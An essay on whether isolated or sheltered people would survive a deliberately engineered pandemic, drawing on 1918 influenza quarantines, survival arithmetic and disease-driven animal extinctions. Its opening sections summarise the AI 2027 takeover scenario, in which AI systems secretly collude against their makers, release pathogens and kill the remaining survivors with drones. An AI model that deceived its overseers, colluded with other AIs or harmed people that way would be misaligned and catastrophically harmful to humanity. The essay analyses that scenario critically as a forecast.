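# Would isolated and sheltered people survive an engineered pandemic meant to kill everyone?

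## What does the AI 2027 scenario say about survivors, and what would count as extinction?

Human extinction is the death of every living human. Researchers who study its possible causes usually include engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks caused by a pathogen that someone has deliberately built or altered. People in remote places are an obvious difficulty for any such scenario. Humans live in a very wide range of environments, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) point out in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across that range and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

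Isolated people already live out of contact with the rest of the world because of distance, work or choice. Examples include the crew of a submerged submarine and the winter staff of an Antarctic station. Sheltered people enter a protected place, such as a bunker, because they have learned of a threat. A refuge is any place, purpose-built or not, that could keep some people alive through a global catastrophe. Whether a pandemic meant to kill everyone would do so depends largely on whether the infection reaches isolated and sheltered people, and on what happens to them afterwards if it doesn't.

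### The race ending

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast about artificial intelligence, contains the best-known recent story of such an attack. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. According to the nonprofit's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over the work of improving AI until they far surpass human experts in every field. In late 2027, OpenBrain finds signs that its best system is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and humans keep control. In the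 other, called the "race" ending, the company continues without slowing down.

The American and Chinese AIs then strike a secret bargain and build a common successor, Consensus-1, which pursues the AIs' goals rather than either country's. For a while people prosper and robots do the work. By mid-2030 humans stand in the way of further expansion, and Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological agents that quietly infect almost everyone. A later trigger makes the infections deadly, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

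AI 2027 gives the survivors half a sentence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors grant their AI superhuman skill, several pathogens at once, and a silent period (the time during which a pathogen spreads before anyone notices it) long enough to reach nearly the whole world. They still assume that the disease would miss some people. Extinction in the scenario therefore also requires follow-up killing (deliberate action against people whom the pathogen missed), which drones carry out. Without the drones, the scenario would end with a few scattered people still alive.

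AI 2027 gives submarine crews and preppers in bunkers as examples of survivors. A crew at sea is out of contact whether or not anyone suspects a plague. But a prepper escapes a silent pathogen only if he is in his bunker before it arrives, and while it spreads unnoticed he has no more reason than his neighbours to go in.

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that extinction scenarios tend to spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on how humanity dies. That is a fair, even generous, description of *AI 2027*. Its passage on the extinction does not state how many people survive the disease or how long the drones need to find them.

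The ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the continuation that seemed most plausible to its writers, not a firm prediction. They call the scenario one of many possible futures and much of it guesswork. In a note to the web edition, they compare guessing the strategy of a superhuman AI to guessing the moves of a much better chess player, and add that they are "not particularly attached to this particular scenario". April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and the pathogens come three years later. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, advised people to read the whole thing as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

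Kokotajlo has since become less committed to the scenario's account of the killing. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objected that biological doom was "far from the slam-dunk" of the story. Kokotajlo (2025) replied in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that he too expected reality to be a lot less clean. He said that he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep things short and simple, and that he could imagine a messy war instead of a single biological strike. He did not think this helped humanity much, since an AI that had already won the trust of its maker and the US government would still have the advantage. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts more weight on the scenario's ending and calls the race branch the only realistic one of the two.

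The forecast dates have also changed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the AI Futures Project had moved back its forecast for AI that can program on its own. In the group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing to delay it. These dates make little difference to the survivors, because a submarine crew would face the same disease and then the same pursuit in any year.

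### What counts as extinction

Public warnings about AI often move between two very different outcomes, the death of everyone and the death of most people. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). The same week, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned, "Most people could die" (quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). If most of the world's 8.3 billion people died, more than four billion could still be alive. If even one submarine crew survived, AI would not have killed all humans.

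*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction in strictly biological terms, as the point when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. It distinguishes this from civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment. Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the institutions, industry and technology that sustain the modern world. Many people may survive it, and the species continues even if their descendants can never rebuild. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose any real influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may be healthy and rich.

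In the race ending, disempowerment comes long before the first death from the attack. Kokotajlo and his co-authors suggest that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. For the next two and a half years, nearly everyone is alive and many are better off than ever. There is no separate stage of collapse, because the economy is booming when the killing starts. A refuge could therefore save the species from extinction but do nothing about disempowerment. People who came out of a bunker into a world run by machines would be survivors, but they would have very little say in what happened next.

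Loss of reproductive viability is also easy to confuse with extinction. If the only survivors were ten elderly people on an island, the species would not yet be extinct, although they would probably be its last members. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that a disease could in principle threaten the species by making nearly everyone infertile instead of killing them. Extinction would then still be about a lifetime away, and people would have those decades to look for a remedy. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist that anyone who argues from lost fertility to extinction must state the assumptions about biology and technology that connect the two.

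*AI 2027* also contains a borderline case, in which robots scan the brains of the dead for study or revival. A joking footnote says that arguably "only a few people actually died". Later the AI keeps bioengineered, human-like creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. Many taxonomists class dogs as a subspecies of wolf, so by analogy the creatures would count as human. But *AI 2027* clearly treats humanity as gone, and describes the stored scans and genomes as the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era". On the biological definition, a stored scan is not a living person, and the ending is an extinction.

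Any claim about extinction also needs a time span. Two hundred people who survive in a bunker for five years have delayed extinction by five years, but whether they have prevented it depends on the conditions outside when they leave.

### Counting the survivors of a disease

The share of a population that a disease kills is the attack rate, *a*, multiplied by the infection fatality rate, *f*. The attack rate is the share of the population that becomes infected. The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people, including those whose infections were never recorded, who die. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5% of the world's people, according to the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, so its *a·f* was between 0.01 and 0.05.

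Let *N* be the world's population and *I* the number of people whom the pathogen never reaches. That leaves *N − I* people exposed to it. A share *a* of them catch the disease and a share *f* of those die, which makes (*N − I*)·*a·f* deaths. Everyone else lives:

survivors = *I* + (*N − I*)(1 − *a·f*)

Suppose first that nobody is out of reach (*I* = 0) and that *N* is 8.3 billion. A disease far worse than any pandemic on record might infect 90% of people (*a* = 0.9) and kill 99% of those it infects (*f* = 0.99). The product of *a* and *f* is 0.891, so about 905 million people would live. About 830 million of them would never have caught the disease, and about 75 million would have recovered from it. Even if the disease killed everyone it infected, the 830 million would still be alive.

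If the pathogen infected everyone and killed all but one in ten thousand (*a* = 1, *f* = 0.9999), about 830,000 people would survive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, makes the same calculation in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and gets a little over 800,000. His team was testing the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They found it hard to describe one, partly because even a pandemic this lethal would leave that many survivors.

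If *I* = 0, the formula gives fewer than one survivor only if the disease spares fewer than one person in 8.3 billion. If *a* and *f* both equal exactly 1, the right-hand side reduces to *I*, so ten thousand people out of reach means ten thousand survivors. The closer *a* and *f* get to 1, the more the outcome depends on isolated and sheltered groups.

This crude formula gives the average number of people alive when the disease has run its course, and leaves out later deaths from hunger, untreated illness or violence. It uses one attack rate and one fatality rate for the entire exposed world, although real rates vary with age, crowding and medical care. If an attacker releases several agents, as in *AI 2027*, *a·f* has to be the share of exposed people killed by all the agents combined.

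A count of survivors also doesn't show where they are, which may matter as much as their number. If 830,000 people survive by chance, evenly spread, a town of 50,000 is left with five, who may be strangers to one another and have no working water supply. An island community that the disease never reached still has its families, boats and habits of working together. A thousand scattered survivors would therefore have different prospects from a thousand living in such a community.

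### Three conditions for extinction

Whether a deliberate pandemic ends in extinction depends on three conditions, though not all of them have to hold:

- The pathogen reaches everyone.
- Nobody whom it reaches survives.
- If anyone is left all the same, that remnant dies out or someone kills it.

A pathogen that reached and killed everyone would cause extinction by itself. In the formula, this is the case where *I* = 0 and both *a* and *f* equal 1. If the pathogen missed or spared anyone, extinction would follow only if the survivors died out or someone killed them.

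Vermeer's team judged that a combination of pathogens probably could be designed to kill nearly 100% of the people it infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly worldwide. Killing 99.99% of people would still leave a population the size of a large city. The key limitation, in the team's view, was that some communities would inevitably isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to infect or otherwise exterminate them. This assumes they would see it in time. The silent period in *AI 2027* removes that warning, which leaves only the groups that were already isolated before anyone knew of a threat.

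Even people who disagree about nearly everything else in the scenario mostly agree that extinction would require a further step. Vermeer concludes that it would take follow-up actions after society had begun to collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki argue from the definition of extinction that a process that could devastate global institutions would still need an additional mechanism to eliminate the people left alive. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, that mechanism is drones.

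A remnant can also die out without anyone hunting it, if its food runs out or it has too few people to sustain a population. Human attackers might have to rely on this, because they may well die of their own pathogen or lose the organisation they would need to search the world for survivors. The AI in the race ending can keep searching after the pandemic because, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, it moves against humans only once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

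## Why did past pandemics miss some communities?

The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed about 50 million people, and possibly twice as many, according to Johnson and Mueller's *Updating the Accounts* (2002). It reached most of the world in three waves, and the second, in the last months of 1918, was the deadliest. A few islands and towns had no deaths during those months. They are the best-documented communities that a pandemic has missed, because officials and newspapers recorded what each place did and when. Older pandemics also missed some communities, but there is much less evidence for those cases.

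### Quarantine in the Pacific

In 1918 the US Navy governed American Samoa, and New Zealand governed neighbouring Western Samoa, now the independent state of Samoa. That November a steamship from Auckland, the *Talune*, brought influenza to Western Samoa. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) reports that between 19 and 22% of Western Samoa's population died, the highest death rate on record for any country or territory in the pandemic. American Samoa, with about 8,000 people, had no influenza deaths.

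American Samoa's governor, John Poyer, had received no official word about the pandemic from Washington. But he and his staff followed press reports and had a plan ready by the time Western Samoa was in trouble, according to Retro Report's *American Samoa Dodged a Pandemic in 1918. Here's What We Learned*. From 23 November, everyone who arrived by ship had to wait five days before landing. The Navy controlled the port at Pago Pago, and residents guarded the rest of the coast. *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic* (Shanks and Brundage, 2012) describes people from Western Samoa setting out in ocean-going canoes to take shelter in American Samoa. Because the quarantine had to keep out people who were trying to get in, remoteness or luck is a less likely explanation for its success.

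McLeod and colleagues found records of border control for 11 South Pacific jurisdictions. Four had a strict quarantine, meaning officials watched all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting anyone ashore. The death rates below come from McLeod and colleagues, except New Caledonia's, which comes from Shanks and Brundage. McLeod and colleagues date American Samoa's first influenza to 1920, with no deaths, while Shanks and Brundage date it to 1926, when about a quarter of the residents fell ill and one in a thousand died.

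| Place | Control on arrivals by sea | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | 5-day quarantine | 1920 or 1926 | 0 or about 1 |
| New Caledonia | 7-day quarantine of ships leaving Australia | July 1921 | about 1 |
| Tasmania | 7-day quarantine | August 1919 | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | 7-day quarantine | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Zealand | no systematic control | October 1918 | 7.4 |
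| Fiji | partial quarantine | 1918 | 52 |
| Tahiti | partial quarantine | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | none | November 1918 | 220 |

*Back to the Future* reports that most maritime quarantines failed in 1918, either because the virus was already in the country or because infected people came through before they felt ill. Officials in Fiji and Tahiti, for example, let passengers without symptoms land at once, which let influenza in. Guam's quarantine rules covered eight diseases, including measles and plague, but not influenza, according to Guampedia's *The 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Guam*. A US Navy vessel brought influenza to the island at the end of October, and 5% of the islanders died within six weeks, according to *Making Local Sense of a Global Disease* (2024).

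Quarantine does not explain all the differences in the table, because death rates also varied greatly between groups on the same island. In Fiji, 5.7% of indigenous people died but only 1.4% of Europeans, according to *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*. The virus reached Hawaii, yet only 0.5% of its people died. Arrival dates are therefore better evidence than low death rates that a place kept the virus out. The two Samoas make the best comparison because their populations and settings were so alike.

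### Towns that shut themselves off

Some communities on the American mainland tried the same thing. *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic* (Markel, Stern and colleagues, 2006) calls the policy protective sequestration, in which a healthy community shuts itself off before the infection arrives. Residents may not leave, and outsiders may not enter unless the authorities admit them, usually after a period of quarantine.

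Gunnison, a mountain town of 1,329 people in Colorado, closed its schools and other public places on 8 October 1918. From 31 October to 20 January 1919 the whole county cut itself off. The town had no cases, and the rest of the county had two, one of them fatal. The naval training station on Yerba Buena, a small island in San Francisco Bay with about 6,000 people, closed on 23 September and had no cases in the two months before it reopened.

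Markel and colleagues searched for communities that had few or no cases and at most one death during the second wave, and found these six. Because they chose only places that had escaped, their study can't show how many other towns closed their roads and caught influenza anyway. The six were also very different from one another. The patients of the Trudeau sanatorium in New York State had tuberculosis, so people already kept away from them. Fletcher, a Vermont village of 737 people, did not sequester itself and had two cases. Markel and colleagues attributed its escape to remoteness, good fortune or the unexplained ways in which the virus skipped some places. They say they cannot prove that the measures worked anywhere, though they think the case is strongest for Yerba Buena and possibly Gunnison.

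Princeton University, another of the six, had 68 student cases and no deaths. If a disease kills 2% of the people it infects, there is about a one in four chance that 68 cases will produce no deaths, so a small community can look protected through luck alone. Princeton would not have counted as an escape if the disease had killed nearly everyone it infected.

Alaska has a larger set of cases. Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund (2025), in *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*, searched newspapers, government papers and death certificates for 14 local units of the territory. Eight had no influenza deaths in the first Alaskan wave. They had put armed guards on the trails and let nobody in, although sled roads, pack trails and railways connected them to infected settlements. The largest was Fairbanks, which had 3,511 people at the 1910 census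 and kept its restrictions for about 80 days. Several Alaska Native villages, including White Mountain and Elim, protected themselves with voluntary quarantines.

Nome closed too, but only for three days. The last steamship of the season arrived on 20 October, and the health officer lifted the quarantine on the 23rd because no passenger had symptoms. Deaths began in early November and reached 334, about 8.5% of the population. In some Alaskan communities more than 90% died. Little snow fell that autumn, so people travelled less than usual, which made the guards' work on the trails easier. Khakurel and colleagues could trace these measures only through the first wave, so the evidence for the eight escapes covers one winter and not the later waves of 1919 and 1920.

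### Doubtful escapes

Popular lists of places that influenza spared also include Marajó, a very large island in the mouth of the Amazon, and St Helena in the South Atlantic, but neither is as well documented as American Samoa. Influenza struck Belém, the state capital across the water from Marajó, between October and December 1918, and *O vírus e a cidade* (Abreu Junior, 2018) reports conflicting counts of the dead there. *A influenza entre nós* (Muniz and Ferias, 2019) describes how it reached Bragança, a smaller town in the same state, in November. Marajó may still have escaped, but if officials could not agree on the number of deaths in Belém, they could easily have missed an outbreak among the island's scattered ranches and villages.

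There is similar doubt about St Helena. Johnson and Mueller report influenza on isolated South Atlantic islands in 1920, but don't name them. They also reject an argument that the pandemic largely spared China, because that argument relied on a lack of records. They point out that missing reports do not prove that nobody was ill, and counts of the dead often left out rural and indigenous people. These people were the most likely to live in remote places.

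Researchers disagree about which of the remotest Pacific islands escaped the 1918 influenza pandemic. McLeod and colleagues found only one area of the South Pacific with no reported influenza between 1918 and 1922, the Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji. Shanks and Brundage think that the New Hebrides, the Solomon Islands and the Gilbert and Ellice Islands probably avoided it too. They add that nobody at the time could test for influenza, so some of these islands may have had it without anyone knowing.

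### How outbreaks miss people

A ship can bring a disease ashore only if someone on board is still infectious when it arrives. On a long voyage, this requires a chain of infections, with each person passing the disease to others before recovering or dying. If each influenza case infects two others after three days, the chain produces 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 cases, or 63 in all, within about 15 days. By then, a ship carrying 60 people would have no one left to infect. A real outbreak lasts somewhat longer because it slows down as fewer people are left to infect, but a voyage of several weeks would often outlast it. Long periods at sea helped the island quarantines of 1918, according to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*. But the *Talune* took only about a week to reach Samoa from Auckland. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and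 territories* reports that by 2009, commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands.

Quarantine adds days of isolation to a voyage. It has to last longer than the time between infection and symptoms, or an infected traveller will come ashore looking healthy. People with influenza can infect others a day or two before they feel ill, and the five or seven days that worked in the Pacific were long enough for most cases to develop symptoms. A quarantine of that length would not have stopped an infection that caused no symptoms for a month.

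Outbreaks also end by themselves in small populations. Let *R* be the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible, and let *s* be the share of people who are still susceptible. Each case then infects *R·s* others on average. Once *s* falls below 1/*R*, that average is less than one and the outbreak shrinks. In the standard model, in which everyone mixes evenly, a disease with an *R* of 2 infects about 80% of the population and misses the other 20%. If *R* is 3, it misses about 6%. To persist after that, the pathogen needs new susceptible people, from births or from outside. The statistician Maurice Bartlett estimated in the 1950s that measles needed a city of a few hundred thousand people to persist without being reintroduced.

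Such a disease eventually dies out on an island of 2,000 people, but this mainly protects the next community along the route, not the islanders who have already caught it. At Mary's Igloo in Alaska, travellers infected the lower part of the settlement, and local teachers imposed a quarantine to protect the upper part. If the outbreak in the lower part ends while such a quarantine is still in place, people in the upper part are never exposed.

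A community can close in time only if news of the infection arrives before the infection does. People in Gunnison and on Yerba Buena watched influenza move west through August and September 1918 and closed before their first case, whereas towns on the East Coast had no time to prepare. A community then has to stop all traffic, including people who look healthy, until the danger is over. This was easier in Gunnison, where ranchers could live largely on their own produce, and on Yerba Buena, where sailors had to obey orders. Closure also depends on people falling visibly ill somewhere else first. Poyer could read about influenza in the newspapers because it was already killing people in other countries.

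Luck plays a part because one infected visitor doesn't always start an epidemic. He may stay in bed, or meet only a few people who happen not to catch it. In one simple model of random transmission, the chance that a single introduction starts no epidemic is 1/*R*, and the chance that none of *n* separate introductions does is (1/*R*)ⁿ. With an *R* of 2, a village escapes half the time if it receives one infected visitor, one time in eight if it receives three, and about one time in a thousand if it receives ten. Of a thousand villages with three visitors each, about 125 would have no epidemic, whatever their residents did. A historian who later looked for villages without influenza would find those 125, some of which would probably have had a quarantine that made no difference.

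### Places that the disease reached later

Influenza eventually reached all four jurisdictions with strict quarantines, but the delay seems to have saved many lives because the disease that arrived was much less deadly. When influenza reached New Caledonia in 1921, about 80% of the indigenous population and 42% of the Europeans fell ill, but only 34 of some 33,000 people died. Tasmania's chief health officer also thought the illness was milder there than on the mainland. McLeod and colleagues suggest that the virus may have weakened over time, though they found little good evidence for this. Shanks and Brundage think a different influenza virus caused the American Samoan epidemic of 1926. On either account, the islanders only had to stay out of reach for a year or two, until the worst was over elsewhere.

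The most isolated islands later had epidemics with death rates on the scale of the 1918 pandemic. On Rotuma, north of Fiji, 3.8% of the people died of influenza or pneumonia in 1927–1928. On Jaluit, in the Marshall Islands, influenza killed 8.6% of the people in 1931. Niue had very few visitors until it got an airfield during the Second World War, and in 1944 an epidemic killed about 4% of its people. Shanks and Brundage suspect that people who had met few respiratory infections were less able to cope with a new one. If that is right, isolation protects people from one pandemic but makes them more vulnerable to the next disease to arrive, even an ordinary one.

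The first measles epidemics on isolated Pacific islands killed up to a quarter of the population, partly because so many adults were ill at once that few could look after the sick, according to *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*. Measles killed about 16% of Rotuma's people in 1911, and the memory of that epidemic helps explain why the island's administrators stopped all shipping for the winter of the 1918 pandemic.

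Older maps of the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347, often show Milan, much of Poland and parts of the Low Countries as nearly untouched. The historian Ole Benedictow argued in *History Today* in 2005 that only Iceland and Finland certainly escaped, because they had tiny populations and little contact abroad, and he doubted that any other region had. Whether Poland was largely spared is still unsettled. In 2022 Adam Izdebski and colleagues compared ancient pollen from across Europe and found that farming had collapsed in some regions but continued or even grown in others, including Poland, which would be unlikely if a large share of people there had died. Milan did have plague deaths in 1348, though apparently fewer than other Italian cities, and a later outbreak hit it hard in 1361. Plague reached Iceland in 1402 and killed perhaps half the population, so isolation had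 delayed the disease by about half a century but had not made it milder.

The peoples of the Americas were isolated the longest. They had no contact with smallpox, measles or the other crowd diseases of Europe for thousands of years, so they had no immunity when ships brought these diseases. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population after Europeans arrived. War, enslavement and hunger contributed to the loss and made the epidemics worse. The diseases came one after another, over generations. On the island of São Luís in northern Brazil, a colonial magistrate wrote that smallpox had reduced eighteen large indigenous villages to three in the 1660s, more than 150 years after Columbus. The epidemics nearly emptied whole regions, but a 90% death toll would still leave millions of survivors across two continents, and some groups in the interior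 had not yet met the newcomers.

### Isolation and chance in a disease without a target

Few of the people who survived the 1918 influenza pandemic did so because of isolation. American Samoa, New Caledonia, Gunnison County and Yerba Buena had a combined population of about 53,000, in a world of nearly two billion. Almost all other survivors either escaped infection without being isolated or were infected and survived. The number who escaped infection is uncertain. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, use a range of 33 to 50% infected, which would leave at least half of the population uninfected. But Humphreys (2018), in *The influenza of 1918*, writes that the virus infected nearly everyone alive but made only a third of the world's people noticeably ill.

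This disagreement greatly affects how many people would have survived in 1918 if the virus had spread in the same way but killed everyone it infected. If half the world avoided infection, about a billion people would have been left. If Humphreys is right, the survivors would have been mainly people on quarantined islands, in guarded towns and in remote groups the virus never reached. Humphreys' figure is hard to check, because infections without symptoms weren't recorded at the time. Even so, the large number of survivors in 1918 isn't proof that influenza failed to reach them.

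Natural diseases also spread without anyone directing them at the people they have missed. Influenza followed troopships, traders and migrants, and coastal towns and transport hubs suffered more than remote areas, according to research that Johnson and Mueller cite. Nobody tried to reintroduce it to Gunnison after the town escaped. The closest thing to a determined attempt to enter a protected community came from people in canoes heading for American Samoa, and they wanted safety. In the simple model of luck above, a place that receives one or two infected visitors has a fair chance of escaping. An attacker who meant to infect everyone would not leave the number of introductions to ordinary travel, so the chance escapes of 1918 are little guide to how many communities would escape an attack.

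The successful quarantines are better evidence, because their barriers worked whether or not a visitor came by accident. They kept out an easily spread disease for months, with no laboratory test for the virus and little equipment beyond ships, guards and a calendar. People may be able to do more than these cases suggest, since most towns in 1918 never tried to close completely against an illness that the great majority of patients survived. Boyd and colleagues argue that a virus as infectious as influenza and as lethal as rabies would justify much more drastic measures. But every closure began with a warning, and most ended within a few months, when the disease outside had become rarer or milder.

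## Could a disease kill every member of a species, and what would an engineered one change?

A pathogen that lives in only one species has to reach a new host before the current one dies or recovers, which becomes harder as hosts become scarce. *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (de Castro and Bolker, 2005) explains that in the simplest models the pathogen therefore always disappears before its host does, and reviews the ways disease could still cause an extinction. Disease has helped drive a few animal species extinct, most of which were already few in number or shared their habitat with another animal that carried the infection.

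### Why the pathogen usually disappears first

The simplest models assume that transmission depends on density, so an infected person meets fewer people when fewer live in the area. Suppose a disease reaches a town of 1,000 people, has an *R* of 2 (each early case infects two others) and kills everyone it infects. At some point 600 people are dead, 50 are ill and 350 are healthy. An infected person now meets 350 healthy people for every 1,000 they would have met at the start, so each case leads to 2 × 350/1,000 = 0.7 new ones. The outbreak shrinks and ends while some of the 350 are still healthy.

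In this model the share of people who escape, *s*, satisfies *s* = e^(−*R*(1 − *s*)), which is close to e^(−*R*) when *R* is large. If the whole world were one such town of 8.3 billion, an *R* of 5 would leave about 58 million people uninfected and an *R* of 10 about 380,000. The expected number falls below one only when *R* is above about 23. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an *R* usually estimated at 12 to 18. The model assumes that a herder in Mongolia is as likely to meet a stranger from Lima as his neighbour, so it doesn't count the people whom distance would protect.

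Transmission doesn't always depend on density, though. People in a half-empty town may still see as many friends and relatives each day as they did before, and people's number of sexual partners depends little on the town's size. In the example, 350 of the 400 people still alive are healthy. If infected people still meet as many people as before, each case leads to 2 × 350/400 = 1.75 new ones, and the outbreak keeps growing. Ecologists call this frequency-dependent transmission. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) write that it is well known that an epidemic of this kind can drive its host extinct.

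This weakens the reassuring theory for humans in particular. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* reports that blood surveys for various human infections fit frequency dependence more or less well, with an *R* that stays about the same in large and small communities. But those surveys compare places where people keep meeting one another. Survivors in a distant valley have no infected contacts, however sociable they are. Frequency dependence makes a disease more likely to destroy a community it enters, but doesn't make it more likely to reach the next one.

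A contagious facial cancer in Tasmanian devils, which are marsupials, is a test of the theory in the wild. The cancer spreads through bites, many of them connected with mating, so its spread may depend little on how many devils are left. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* warned that the disease might therefore wipe out the species, but it also noted that no pathogen confined to one host was known to have driven that host extinct. The devils are still threatened but have survived so far and are rapidly evolving resistance, as McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024) describe in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*.

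Low numbers don't protect a species from a pathogen that has a reservoir, meaning an animal population or environment where the pathogen persists without that species. White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease of hibernating bats, has wiped out several North American species across whole regions. The fungus survives in caves without bats, so it is still there when only a few return.

Small populations can also die out by chance, since an outbreak that would spare 20% of a large population may spare none of a group of ten. De Castro and Bolker compared the theory with field studies, which most often gave small starting numbers and reservoirs as explanations. The two can also work together. In *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, MacPhee and Greenwood (2013) think that a single outbreak could end a species only under the most extreme conditions. They think it much more likely that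 a pathogen would return from a reservoir year after year until between about 50 and 500 animals remained, and that some other misfortune would then kill the rest.

### Species that disease has helped to wipe out

Infectious disease contributed to 31 of 833 documented extinctions of plants and animals between 1500 and 2008, or 3.7%, according to a count by Smith and colleagues. McCallum and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, because few people looked for pathogens in dying species and the evidence usually disappears with the host. Conservation listings can also overstate the role of disease. Smith and colleagues checked 223 critically endangered species listed as threatened by disease and found no conclusive evidence of that threat for the great majority.

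The best-documented case among mammals is that of two rat species found only on Christmas Island, an isolated 135-square-kilometre island in the Indian Ocean. They were abundant in 1887. In 1899 a ship apparently brought black rats, and within a few years people saw sick native rats crawling along the footpaths. Both species were gone by 1908. Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested 21 museum specimens for a blood parasite common in black rats. Six contained its DNA, including native rats caught after 1899, while three native rats caught before that year had none.

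The study had only three early specimens, all from one of the two species. A second laboratory fully confirmed only three of the six positive results. The black rats might also have eaten the native rats or taken their food. Wyatt and colleagues doubt this, because black rats live alongside another rat species on eight of the Marshall Islands, and because Christmas Island's native shrew, which was probably not susceptible to the parasite, was still alive in 1985. MacPhee and Greenwood, who both worked on the study, regard it as the only one that properly identifies disease as the main cause of a mammal's extinction.

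The native rats lived nowhere else and had never been exposed to the parasite, while the black rats that carried it mostly survived it. An isolated human community is in much the same position once an infection gets in, as the later epidemics on remote Pacific islands showed. The human species as a whole is not in that position, because it has populations on every continent and thousands of islands.

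Amphibians are widely distributed, but a fungus that causes chytridiomycosis, a fatal skin disease, has contributed to the extinction of more than 70 species and endangered about 500, more than any other known pathogen. The fungus came from the Korean peninsula, and the amphibian trade spread it around the world over the last century. Researchers identified it only in the 1990s, after many frog populations had collapsed. Adults of some species and tadpoles of many others tolerate the fungus, so ponds and streams remain infectious while vulnerable frogs die. Many of the lost species also faced habitat destruction and pollution, and MacPhee and Greenwood consider it uncertain how many of them disease killed. Even so, amphibians are the clearest evidence that one pathogen can threaten hosts on several continents when trade carries it and other animals keep it alive.

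A natural refuge has protected some of Hawaii's native birds from disease. At least 12 species disappeared around 1900, probably in large part because introduced mosquitoes spread malaria. Several others survive only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for transmission. This physical barrier would fail if the mountains warmed. The Polynesian land snail *Partula turgida* died out despite being sheltered in London Zoo. A predatory snail had already eliminated it in the wild, and a parasitic infection then killed the last colony at the zoo. The parasite may have been in the colony from the beginning.

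### What deliberate design might change

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) write in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment. Evolution may also select against pathogens that are both extremely lethal and extremely contagious. Some existing diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and other, mostly mild ones infect over 95% of a population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that biotechnology might combine these traits in one pathogen.

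The link between severity and spread comes from natural selection. A pathogen that quickly kills people or keeps them in bed has less time to infect others, so strains that leave people well enough to move around often spread more. A designed pathogen may not have gone through that selection. But selection would start again after release, and if milder variants spread better, they might displace the original and leave some people immune to it. The link is also weak when death comes long after people become infectious. HIV had spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, because most infected people feel well for years.

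If a rare genetic trait protected one person in ten thousand from one pathogen, and resistance to a second pathogen required a different, equally rare trait, only one person in a hundred million would have both, or about 83 people in the world. The number could be much higher if the same trait gave some protection against both. Several diseases at once have nearly destroyed whole peoples. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite losses of 86% among the Massachusett, 95% among the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% among the Western Abenaki, all in north-eastern North America, after European diseases arrived.

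Releasing several pathogens instead of one would reduce the number of people who survive through luck or biology, but most of those protected by isolation would still survive. A crew that has met nobody since the release would avoid all the dozen agents in *AI 2027* as surely as it would avoid one.

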